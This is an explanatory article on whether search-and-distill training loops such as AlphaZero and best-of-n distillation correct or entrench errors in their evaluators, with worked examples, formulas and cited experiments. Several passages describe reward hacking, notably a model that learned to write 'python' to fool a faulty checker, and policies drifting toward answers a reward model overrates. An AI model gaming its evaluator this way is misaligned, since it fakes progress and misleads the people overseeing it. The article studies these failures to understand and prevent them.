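# Whether search-and-distill training loops correct or entrench evaluator errors

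## What is a search-and-distill loop, and what is an evaluator error?

A search-and-distill loop trains a machine-learning system on an improved version of its own output. A network proposes a move in a game or an answer to a question. A search procedure then uses extra computation to find something better, and the network trains on what the search found. The retrained network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Such loops produced programs that play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) above human level, and researchers now train language models with closely related methods.

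The search needs a way to tell better options from worse ones, and many of these systems use another learned network to score them. That network makes mistakes, so a policy trained on the search's choices learns the mistakes along with the improvements. Whether later rounds correct or reinforce those mistakes depends mostly on what the scoring network is trained on.

### The parts of the loop

The *policy* is the network that proposes choices, either by assigning a probability to each move in a board position or by writing an answer to a question. The *evaluator* is whatever scores the positions or answers. In a game program it is usually a value network, which estimates how the game will end from a given position. For a language model it can be a reward model (a network trained on people's judgements of answers) or a language model instructed to act as a judge. *Search* uses the policy and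 evaluator together to find a better choice than the policy's first one. *Distillation* trains a network to produce that choice directly, without search. The distilled policy then replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

Tree search suits problems in which one choice leads on to another. From the current position the program builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulated line of play at a time. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper that introduced the program MuZero, divide each simulation into selection, expansion and backup. During selection the program walks down the tree, taking at each position $s$ the move $a$ with the largest value of

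$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average score of the lines tried so far through that move, $P$ is the policy's probability for it, $N(s,a)$ counts the simulations that have taken it, $N(s)$ is the total over all moves, and $c$ is a weight that grows slowly with $N(s)$. So a move attracts simulations if its lines have scored well, or if the policy rates it highly and few simulations have tried it. Expansion comes when the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree: the evaluator scores it. Backup adds that score to the averages of every move on the path. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games. At the end, the visit counts of the moves at the root show how the search divided its effort, and the most visited move is normally the one to play.

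In best-of-n, a cruder method, the policy produces n complete answers, the evaluator scores each one, and the program keeps the top scorer. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) uses a loop of this kind outside language. Each round runs best-of-100 on 1,000 fresh problem instances, then fine-tunes both the policy and the value network on the resulting data. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of self-improving systems, point out that more attempts improve the result even when the quality per attempt stays flat. Best-of-n alone does not change the policy, and only distillation can transfer the gain to it.

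### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named the general scheme expert iteration. The search is the expert and the network is its apprentice. In each round, the apprentice plays games against itself to generate positions, and the expert searches from each position to produce a target. A new apprentice trains to imitate these targets, then guides the expert's search in the next round. The scheme uses both because search finds strong play only for the position it starts from, while a network can generalise from the results to positions that no search has visited.

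The experiments used Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite edges. The form of the training target affected how well the network played. One network learned only the move that the search chose, while another learned the share of simulations that each move received. The two mispredicted the search's move about equally often (47.0% and 47.7% of the time), but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games between them. Using the apprentice to guide the search produced a much larger gain. Guided search beat unguided search with the same number of simulations in 97% of games, while doubling the simulations of unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%.

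AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), is the best-known loop of this type. The program starts from random play with no knowledge beyond the rules, plays both sides using tree search, and trains its policy on the search's visit counts and its value network on the game results. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a champion program with a handcrafted evaluator, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

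*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) explicitly borrows the idea from AlphaZero and applies it to language models. Its model, PAWN, is a single network that acts as both policy and evaluator. It writes a prose explanation of a chess position, along with a best move, three promising moves and an evaluation. The first version learned the format from explanations that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote for 15,000 positions, after the researchers removed explanations with illegal moves or mistakes. From then on, version k uses its own promising moves and evaluations to guide a search, and version k+1 trains on the improved explanations.

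### Two things to train, and two labels

A round can train the policy, the evaluator, or both. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, write expert iteration as the minimisation of a sum over the searched positions:

$$\sum_{s}\Big[\ell_{\pi}\big(F^{\pi}(s),\,\pi^{E}(s)\big)+\lambda_v\,\ell_v\big(F^{v}(s),\,\hat v(s)\big)\Big]$$

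The first term measures how far the policy's output $F^{\pi}$ is from the search's choice $\pi^{E}$. The second, weighted by $\lambda_v$, measures how far the evaluator's score $F^{v}$ is from a label $\hat v$. Setting $\lambda_v$ to zero trains only the policy.

The policy's label always comes from the search, but the evaluator's label may be, in their words, "a planner estimate, an observed return, or a bootstrapped target". The formula treats these alike, yet whether training corrects the evaluator's errors depends almost entirely on which one is used. An observed return is the result of a game played to its end, so if the evaluator overrates a kind of position, returns from those positions will be lower than its scores and training will pull the scores down. A planner estimate is the search's averaged score, which is largely built from the evaluator's own scores. A bootstrapped target,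 in the narrow sense, combines observed rewards with a planner estimate. For Atari video games, MuZero adds up ten steps of real reward and uses the search's estimate for the rest, though for board games it uses the final result. "Bootstrapped" can also reasonably cover any label computed from the evaluator's own estimates, including planner estimates.

In their Hex experiments, Anthony and colleagues compared training with an evaluator fitted to real game results against training with no learned evaluator. At first they trained only a policy, and their search scored new positions by rollouts, playing random legal moves to the end of the game and recording the winner. After about 550,000 positions, they had the latest apprentice play a game out from each stored position, labelled the position with the winner, and trained a combined policy and value network on these labels. The search then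 averaged the value network's estimate with the rollout's. This run created another 7.4 million move choices, while a policy-only run continued for equal time. The run with the value network ended up clearly stronger, both with search and using the raw network alone. No third run fitted the evaluator to the search's own estimates, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from having a value network and how much came from training it on real results.

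Small advantages per round also add up. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) ran otherwise similar Hex loops with three search methods of different strength. The gaps between the players widened during training because each round started from a player trained on a better or worse expert. An error that gets into a round's data would plausibly build up in the same way.

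### Where outside truth can enter

Outside truth is any signal that the loop's own networks cannot alter. It has three possible points of entry.

Real results can first enter the loop inside the search tree. When AlphaZero's search reaches a finished game, it backs up the result given by the rules instead of using the value network. MuZero, which learns a model of the game and doesn't use the rules inside its tree, always uses the network's value, even at positions where the game is over. The Hex program's rollouts also bring in real results, though these come from random play. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026), a robotics paper, sets each state's value label to the fraction of successful end points among the branches below it, and gives more weight to labels based on more end points. This route is limited early in a long game,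 when few simulated lines reach an ending.

The final result of a game or task provides a ground-truth label for every position along the way, including openings that no search could follow to the end. These labels are noisy, since a single result may reflect a blunder forty moves later. The result also depends on who was playing. In the Hex experiments, the apprentice played the labelling games because games between full searches would have taken too much computation, so the value network learned what a position was worth to the apprentice, the weaker player.

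The last way for outside truth to enter the loop is through people who label answers or programs that check them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, distinguishes programs that compare a final answer with a reference, programs that execute the response (running code against tests, or passing a proof to a proof checker), and language models that judge a response against a reference. These labels are "outside" only in the sense that training cannot change them, and they can still be wrong. In one set of results the paper cites, rule-based checkers for mathematics were right in at least 99% of the cases they accepted, but rejected 7 to 14% of correct answers. A label no longer counts as outside truth if the policy can edit its own test files, or if the reward is a majority vote among the policy's own answers.

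### Random and systematic error

An evaluator error is the gap between the evaluator's score and the true value. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if, once the true value is fixed, it doesn't depend on the question or the answer. It is systematic if it depends on some property of them, such as a keyword or a format. This distinction matters most for training because a policy can learn to produce a keyword that triggers a systematic error, but it can't learn to trigger random ones.

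For a checker that only accepts or rejects, Gupta and Joshi give the arithmetic. Suppose it wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of good ones, whatever they contain. With $r^*$ equal to 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, the expected reward is

$$\rho^{+} + (1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-})\,r^{*}$$

With both error rates at 20%, good answers earn 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.2, so good answers still score higher, but by a smaller margin than they would without errors. These are averages, and a search that keeps only the top scorer also collects answers whose random error happened to be large and positive.

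Egashira and colleagues planted errors of both types in an otherwise perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but left the final accuracy much the same. When the checker systematically accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code with arbitrary results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept doing the sums, and accuracy levelled off at about 64%. The experiment used reinforcement learning against a fixed checker rather than distillation with a learned evaluator, so it bears on search-and-distill loops by analogy, but the analogy is close because both procedures reinforce whatever scores well.

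### What it means to correct or entrench an error

Take a set $X$ of choices that the search has selected and the evaluator overrates. Let $V_k(x)$ be the evaluator's score for choice $x$ after round $k$, and $V^*(x)$ its true value. The average error on the set is

$$e_k=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big(V_k(x)-V^*(x)\big)$$

A loop *corrects* the error if $e_k$ shrinks towards zero over rounds in which the search exploits it. A loop *entrenches* the error if $e_k$ stays the same or grows while the policy gives more and more probability to choices that exploit it. It does neither if the error persists but the policy moves away from it. For example, when the planted fault made the checker reject correct answers in one common format, the model stopped using that format, so the unchanged fault no longer mattered much. Because a frozen evaluator doesn't change, it can never correct an error in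 this sense, and at best the policy moves away from the error.

Measuring any of this requires a source of true values other than the evaluator. In a game, researchers can play out the disputed positions many times, and repeat this as the players improve, because a position's value depends on who plays it. Egashira and colleagues chose sums because exact answers were available. At every training step, they recorded the checker's reward, the true reward and both error rates on 256 fresh answers. In the run where the checker accepted near misses, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 and true performance stalled. The checker had not changed, but the policy had moved toward answers that the checker misjudged, which is how entrenchment appears in data.

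Two convenient measures can mislead. The evaluator's own score may rise while errors get worse, and Pu and colleagues collect several examples of this. An error rate averaged over typical answers at the start of training is also a poor guide, because the sums experiment collapsed completely even when the initial rate of false acceptance was very low.

The table describes four common loops in these terms. The last trains by reinforcement rather than imitation. The model samples a group of answers, and the update makes the ones the checker accepts more likely relative to the rest of the group.

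| Loop | What trains the policy | What trains the evaluator | Outside truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Visit counts from tree search | Results of games against itself | The rules, at finished games in the tree and at the end of every game played |
| Best-of-n distillation, usual form | The answer that a reward model scores highest among n | Nothing during the loop; developers fit the reward model beforehand and freeze it | Human labels, before the first round only |
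| Self-rewarding language model | Answers that the same model, acting as judge, prefers | No outside label; the judge shifts as training changes the shared network | None after the starting data |
| Answer-checked reasoning training | The checker's verdicts on groups of sampled answers | Nothing; the checker is a fixed program | Answer keys, program tests or proof checkers, in every round |

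## How does a search turn an evaluator's error into training data?

A search can choose an option because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, and the chosen option becomes a training example either way. Overrated options are more likely to be chosen than equally good options that are underrated. As a result, the evaluator's scores for the chosen options will usually be too high on average, even if its errors average zero over all candidates.

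### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In one of its examples (reprinted in Ben-Haim's 2019 *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*), three options are all worth zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who always takes the top option should expect to be disappointed by that much. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

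Ben-Haim gives a short proof that covers far more than the normal distribution. Write $v_i$ for an option's true value and $\tilde v_i$ for its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^*}-v_{i^*}\;\ge\;\tilde v_{i^*}-v_{i'}\;\ge\;\tilde v_{i'}-v_{i'}$$

The first inequality holds because no true value is higher than $v_{i'}$, and the second because no estimate is higher than $\tilde v_{i^*}$. If every estimate is right on average, the last expression averages zero, so the first expression, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate, must average zero or more. This holds even if the estimates aren't independent.

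The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best one then wins more often on merit. With three options, the expected disappointment is 0.54 when they are spaced one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are spaced two apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of an error in their simulation. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, so the curse fades much more slowly than it first reported.

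Errors also do less damage when the options share them. Suppose two equally good options each receive an estimate that is too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate is too high on average. If the errors always agree, the estimates are too high only 50% of the time, and the bias disappears. In a search, an error therefore influences the choice only if it differs between the candidates. A reward model that overrates every answer about medicine by the same amount will still rank those answers correctly, but one that overrates confident answers can rank them above better ones.

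### How much of a high score is real quality

In practice candidates differ in quality as well as in error. Suppose that quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the evaluator's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The variances add up to 2, so scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner of best-of-16 has an expected score of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.

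*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the rule for dividing that score. When both means are zero, a candidate with score $s$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

When quality and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so about 1.25 of the winner's expected score of 2.50 is quality and 1.25 is error. A perfect evaluator would have picked a winner with an expected quality of 1.77, so the noise lowers the winner's quality by about half a standard deviation. The winner is still much better than an average candidate. If the error's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the winner's expected score would rise to 3.95, but its expected quality would fall to 0.79.

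More search still helps under these assumptions. Best-of-256 raises the expected score to about 4.0 and the expected quality to about 2.0. Independent normal noise inflates scores, but it can't make a higher score predict lower quality. In the paper's experiments, true quality eventually fell as scores rose, so the scores must have contained some other kind of error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as that reversal.

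Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy and combine it with a prior expectation. In the example above, this means halving every score, which brings the winner's 2.50 down to an accurate 1.25. But the ranking doesn't change, so the same candidate wins and the policy trains on the same example. The remedy changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others, because the noisier ones then shrink more. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. This is a serious difficulty for a learned evaluator, because developers seldom know in advance which kinds of answer it scores inaccurately.

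### Errors that cancel or reverse the gain

Evaluator error that is independent of quality can still eliminate the benefit of selection if it is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a rule that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of true quality, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected quality of the kept outputs back to the unselected average, because almost every extreme score comes from a very large error that carries no information about quality. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising with the threshold.

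To see which case applied in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. A game program's estimated chance of winning lies between 0 and 1, so it can't have a heavy tail. The assumption of independence is less plausible, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice.

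*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives answer length as an example of an error that depends on the answer. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may learn to reward length itself, even at lengths where more words no longer help.

A small change to the normal example shows how such an error can make search select worse answers. Suppose one answer in 100 has a feature that leads the evaluator to score it at 7, which ordinary answers almost never reach, although its true quality is −1, worse than average. Best-of-n will then return a misjudged answer whenever the n answers include at least one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^n$.

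| Answers sampled | Chance that the winner is a misjudged answer | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.91 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.40 |
| 256 | 92% | −0.77 |

The search is still well worth running with 16 samples, but with 256 samples and the same evaluator, the answers it selects are worse than answers picked at random. A developer who tested the evaluator on a hundred ordinary answers would expect to see the error once.

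### The same bias inside the evaluator's label

So far the error has reached only the policy, through the choice it learns to imitate. It can also reach the evaluator if the winner's score becomes a training label. The standard example is Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action in each state. After an action brings a reward $R$ and leads to a new state $S'$, the method moves its estimate towards

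$$Y=R+\gamma\max_a Q(S',a)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. As van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, this formula uses the same values both to select the next action and to evaluate it. An action that wins because of a positive error passes that error into the label. The result is known as maximisation bias. If the errors are spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ over $m$ equally good actions, the highest estimate is too high by $\epsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, or about $0.82\,\epsilon$ with ten actions. The paper also proves a version that doesn't assume independent errors. If $m$ actions are equally good and their errors sum to zero with a mean square of $C$, the highest estimate must be too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$.

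The bias then spreads because the inflated value of one state goes into the label of the state before it. An equal rise in every value would be harmless because it wouldn't change the ranking of actions, but in practice some values rise more than others. van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on Atari games and compared its estimates with the rewards the trained player collected. In the six games they plotted, the estimates ended up consistently too high. In the two games with the most extreme overestimation, the player's scores dropped when the overestimation began.

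Their fix, Double DQN, lets one network choose the action and an older copy estimate its value. An error then has to appear in both copies to inflate the label. This reduced the overestimates and produced better scores, though *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the fix as partial. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that it offered little improvement in simulated robot control, where the policy changes slowly and the two copies stay nearly identical. They instead trained two evaluators separately and used the lower score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, applied the same idea to best-of-n by taking the lowest score from five reward models.

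A second evaluator helps only where its errors differ from the first one's. Fujimoto and colleagues note that their two evaluators aren't fully independent, partly because they learn from the same stored experience. A fault in that data will probably appear in both, and if it inflates both scores, taking the lower one still gives an overestimate. They also warn of a feedback loop in which the evaluator overrates a poor action, the next policy update reinforces that action, and the following update starts from the altered policy.

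### Two moves over several rounds

A simplified, hypothetical example with two moves shows how much that loop depends on the evaluator's label. Move A wins 60% of games, and the evaluator correctly scores it at 0.6. Move B wins 30%, but the evaluator scores it at 0.8. The search therefore prefers B, and whether the loop corrects or entrenches the error depends on how it trains the evaluator.

Suppose first that the program plays many games and then moves the chosen move's score halfway to the observed win rate. It plays B, wins 30% of the time, and lowers B's score from 0.8 to 0.55. The search now picks A, whose score is 0.6. The program wins 60% of its games with A, which matches that score, so the scores stop changing.

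The loop has found the better move, but B's score is still 0.25 too high, half its original error, and no new games will test it while A scores higher. If an unlucky run of results pushed A's score below B's 0.55, the search would return to B, and another round of losses would lower B's score to about 0.43. This kind of correction puts the leading moves in the right order without making every score accurate, and it does not correct underrated moves that the search never tries.

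Now suppose the evaluator is fixed and the loop trains only the policy, by best-of-4 distillation. The policy starts by proposing B 20% of the time. B wins whenever it appears among the four samples, which has probability $1-0.8^4$, or 59%. A policy that copies the winners exactly will then propose B 59% of the time, and in the next round B wins with probability $1-0.41^4$, or 97%.

| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
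|---|---|---|---|
| Share of move B | 20% | 59% | 97% |
| Evaluator's average score | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| True win rate | 54% | 42% | 31% |

To a developer who watched only the scores, this run would look like steady progress.

The size of B's error matters less here than the ranking it produces. If the evaluator scored B at 0.5, still 0.2 too high, A would win every comparison in which it appeared, and A's share would go from 80% to 99.8% in one round. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, not the size of their scores, and conjectures that this makes a reward model's errors harder to exploit. The conjecture is reasonable when exaggerated scores leave the ranking intact, but using only the ranking offers no protection when the ranking itself is wrong.

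### Many small rounds equal one large search

The jump from 20% to 97% follows a general rule. Let $F(s)$ be the probability that a single answer from the policy scores $s$ or less. The best of $n$ independent answers scores $s$ or less only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $F(s)^n$. If distillation is exact, the new policy's single answers have this distribution. Best-of-n on the new policy then gives $\big(F(s)^n\big)^n=F(s)^{n^2}$, and after $k$ rounds the distribution is

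$$F_k(s)=F(s)^{\,n^k}$$

So $k$ rounds of best-of-n, with exact distillation and a fixed ranking, give the same policy as one round of best-of-$n^k$. Two rounds of best-of-4 equal one round of best-of-16, which gives $1-0.8^{16}$, or about 97%. In the earlier example with one misjudged answer in 100, two rounds of best-of-16 would produce the policy in the bottom row of the table.

Sessa and colleagues use this result to save computation. Ten rounds of best-of-2 need only two samples per question in each round, but in theory they match best-of-1,024. This is a problem when the evaluator is wrong, because a small $n$ can make the selection in each round look weak while the total selection pressure grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The usual measure of how far best-of-$n$ moves a policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions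 differ. Coste and colleagues give it as $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Replacing $n$ with $n^k$ gives roughly $k\log n-1$, so each further round adds about $\log n$ to the divergence from the starting policy.

In the limit, the policy produces only the answers the evaluator scores highest. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated best-of-n converges, and that without any restraint its limit is a policy no other policy can beat in the evaluator's comparisons. The paper also analyses a version that mixes the original policy back in at every round. This version converges to a compromise between high scores and the original policy, which limits how far an evaluator error can shift the policy but does not remove the error.

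Real loops only approximate the rule, because a distilled network copies its targets imperfectly and each round trains on a limited number of samples. An overrated answer that the policy produces once in a million attempts will probably not appear in a first round of a few thousand samples, so that round can't amplify it. Once the answer appears, its share grows by a factor of nearly $n$ per round while it is still rare. A developer may therefore see several harmless rounds before a sudden change.

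### An evaluator that trains on its own choice

In the last version of the two-move example, the evaluator trains on labels derived from its own scores. The loop labels the higher-scored move 1 and the other move 0, then moves each score halfway to its label. B goes from 0.8 to 0.9, then to 0.95, while A goes from 0.6 to 0.3, then to 0.15. After these two updates, with no game played, B's error has grown from 0.5 to 0.65, and the evaluator now underrates A by 0.45.

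The same procedure would have helped if the first ranking had been right. If B had started at 0.5, A would have risen to 0.8 and then 0.9, and the search would have kept choosing A, the better move, by a growing margin. The procedure strengthens whichever preference it starts with, so its benefit depends on how often the evaluator is right before training begins.

Later outcomes may not correct the error. Suppose that after these two rounds the program starts training on the results of real games, as in the first version, and always plays the top-scored move. It plays B and loses often, so B's score falls towards its true value of 0.3. But A, the better move, now has a score of 0.15, so the program keeps choosing B and never collects the results that would raise A's score.

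## How do game results correct a value network that search has misled?

Game results can reveal errors in a program's move preferences because the program plays its preferred moves in real games and trains its evaluator on who won. Training the evaluator only on the preferences themselves would not expose those errors. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) set out the standard version of this method for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. Its successor, AlphaZero, uses the same training rule for Go, chess and shogi.

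### The training rule

A single network with weights $\theta$ takes a position $s$ and returns a vector $p$ and a number $v$. The vector gives a probability for each move. The number rates the position for the player to move, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The weights start at random values.

AlphaGo Zero plays against itself in batches of 25,000 games, with a tree search of 1,600 simulations before every move. The visit counts $N(s,a)$ become the search's move probabilities:

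$$\pi_a=\frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

For the first 30 moves $\tau$ is 1, so the program plays each move with a probability proportional to its visits. After that $\tau$ is close to 0, and the program plays the most visited move. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program stores a record $(s,\pi,z)$ for every position in the game, where $z$ is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts $\theta$ on positions from the latest 500,000 games to reduce the loss

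$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Only the first term contains the result. If the network rates a position at 0.6 and the player loses, the squared error is 2.56. If the player wins, it is 0.16. Over many games from a position that the player wins with probability $q$, the average error is smallest at $v=2q-1$. The term therefore moves the score towards the real win rate, on a scale where 80% becomes 0.6 and 30% becomes −0.4.

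The second term is the distillation step. It is smallest when the policy's probabilities $p$ equal the search's probabilities $\pi$, and it does not depend on the game's result $z$. If the search gave 90% of its visits to a losing move, this term pushes the policy's probability for that move towards 90%, even if the program lost the game.

The third term penalises large weights, with $c$ set to 0.0001, to stop the network from memorising particular games.

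Training the policy to match the search's moves also affects the value estimate, because the same network produces both. Silver and colleagues trained different designs on one fixed set of self-play games and found that a combined network had a lower value error than separate policy and value networks, and played about 600 Elo points better. The policy target helps the network represent the board, but it adds no information about who won.

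Before a retrained network can generate new games, it must win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network. An equally strong network would pass this test only about 2% of the time. The test is a second use of real game results, but it measures only overall strength, so it can easily miss an error that affects one game in a thousand.

### Following one overrated position

Suppose the network scores position X as if a group of Black's stones were safe, when White can capture it. The network gives Black a score of 0.6, but Black wins only 30% of games from X, so the true value is −0.4. One move earlier, Black could instead have played towards position Y, which the network correctly scores at 0.2. The earlier two-move example used the same odds.

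Simulations that reach X return 0.6 and those that reach Y return 0.2, so the search gives most of its visits to the move towards X. The policy learns to propose that move, so the next search favors it from the start. Up to this point, the loop amplifies the error just as best-of-n distillation does.

The difference appears when Black plays the move. White captures the stones, and Black loses seven games out of ten. At a score of 0.6, the slope of the squared error is 3.2 after a loss and −0.8 after a win. With 70% losses, the average slope is 2.0, so training lowers the score. The slope shrinks as the score falls and reaches zero at −0.4. Well before that, the score for X drops below 0.2 and the search begins to choose Y over X. Training on the new visit counts then makes the policy stop proposing the move towards X.

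This is corrective feedback, and it depends on labelling X with the result rather than with the search's own estimate.

The losses happen only if White finds the capture, and White uses the same network, which scores X wrongly. Search can compensate by looking further ahead. A few moves later, the stones may be so obviously in danger that the network scores the position accurately, and the search averages those later scores into its estimate for X.

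In a Reddit discussion with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, Thomas Anthony of the Hex experiments gave a similar explanation for why these loops train so stably. A player without search first learns to steer towards positions that its opponent plays badly, and only later learns that those positions are not good against better play. A program with tree search examines the positions while it is still deciding whether to enter them, so it can find the opponent's better reply before it trains the network to aim for them.

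If White's search misses the capture too, Black wins games it should have lost, and the results support the wrong score. Some errors survived in KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in much the same way, even though the rules scored every game correctly.

### Moves that the search avoids

Losses correct overrated moves, but the program may never play a move it underrates. To vary its play, AlphaGo Zero chooses its first 30 moves in proportion to their visits. It also mixes random noise into the policy's probabilities at the start of every search, with a weight of 25%. A move that the policy rates at 0.1% would start at about 2.6% if it received a tenth of the noise. The search can still reject the move if the value network underrates the positions it leads to, so the noise guards better against a bad policy than against a bad value network.

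Silver said that the right kind of exploration was important for keeping training out of dead ends. Random noise may not be essential in every game, since Anthony reported that his Hex training loops learned stably without it.

Resignation can also let the evaluator's errors into the labels. To save computation, the program resigns when the search's values fall below a threshold, and the game counts as a loss. If the network underrates a position badly enough, the program will resign a game it could have won, and the recorded loss will reinforce the low score. To limit these errors, AlphaGo Zero plays 10% of its games to the end even when the values fall below the threshold. It uses these games to estimate how often it would have resigned a winnable game, and sets the threshold to keep that rate below 5%.

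### Finished games inside the search tree

Near the end of a game, the search can correct the evaluator before the result is known, because many simulations reach final positions, which the rules score exactly.

Suppose the network gives Black 0.6 in a late position that Black is losing. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations reach finished games that Black has lost, each scored −1, and the other 400 stop at positions still scored at 0.6, the average is −0.6. The network's score hasn't changed, but the search now rates the position as bad for Black. A search from one move earlier will therefore give fewer visits to the move that leads there. In this case, the visit counts give the policy some accurate information, which came from the rules of the game rather than the evaluator.

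The correction can then spread backwards through the game. Once the program plays the last moves well, game results are a better measure of the positions just before those moves. The value network learns to score those positions more accurately, and searches that start earlier can use the improved scores.

### How much one result can teach

A game's final result records the actual outcome but contains very little information. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, which introduced KataGo, points out that every move supplies a full set of search probabilities as a policy target, while an entire game supplies only one independent win or loss. If games lasted 200 moves, 25,000 games would supply five million policy targets but only 25,000 independent results.

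Large errors still show up quickly. If the network predicts an 80% win rate from a position but the program wins only 30% of games from there, a dozen games will produce about four wins instead of nearly ten. If the network predicts 52% and the program wins 50%, it would take about 2,500 games for the gap to reach two standard errors. Few positions past the opening recur that often, so the network must generalise from similar ones. New games also replace only 5% of the training data in each round, which slows correction further.

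A game's result doesn't identify the mistake that decided it. When the program loses because it misjudged one group of stones, every position in the game is labeled a loss, and the network needs many games to learn which feature of the board was responsible. KataGo therefore also predicts who will own each point on the board at the end. If White captures a group that the network expected Black to keep, training corrects the prediction at those points directly. Wu found that the additional targets, which included the final score, made learning much more efficient. He presents the explanation about misjudged groups as an intuition and says he has no formal evidence for it.

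AlphaGo Zero's training history is consistent with gradual correction. After ten hours of training it favoured a weak corner move, which it later abandoned. It learned to handle ladders, the capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, much later than human beginners do. According to Silver, it would occasionally play out a ladder across the board when it already understood the rest of the game well, but the fully trained program read every meaningful ladder correctly in the games the team analysed. This evidence comes from the moves the program played, so it shows that the policy changed but doesn't directly measure the value network's error.

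### The "delusion" positions

The most direct evidence comes from errors that DeepMind found in earlier versions of AlphaGo, before the 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The program sometimes misread the board systematically, and these "delusions", as the team called them, could last for many moves. DeepMind's David Silver said that using less human knowledge of Go and relying more on reinforcement learning finally fixed them, although it was tempting to add human knowledge instead.

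In the Communications of the ACM interview *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver described a test set of 100 such positions. AlphaZero evaluated more of them correctly as training continued, and eventually got all of them right. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the program fixed the same delusions in roughly the same order.

The repeated order is the most informative result. If the fixes had been accidents of particular weights, their order should have differed each time. The growth during training also matters because it shows errors disappearing within one loop, not just a difference between an old program and a new one.

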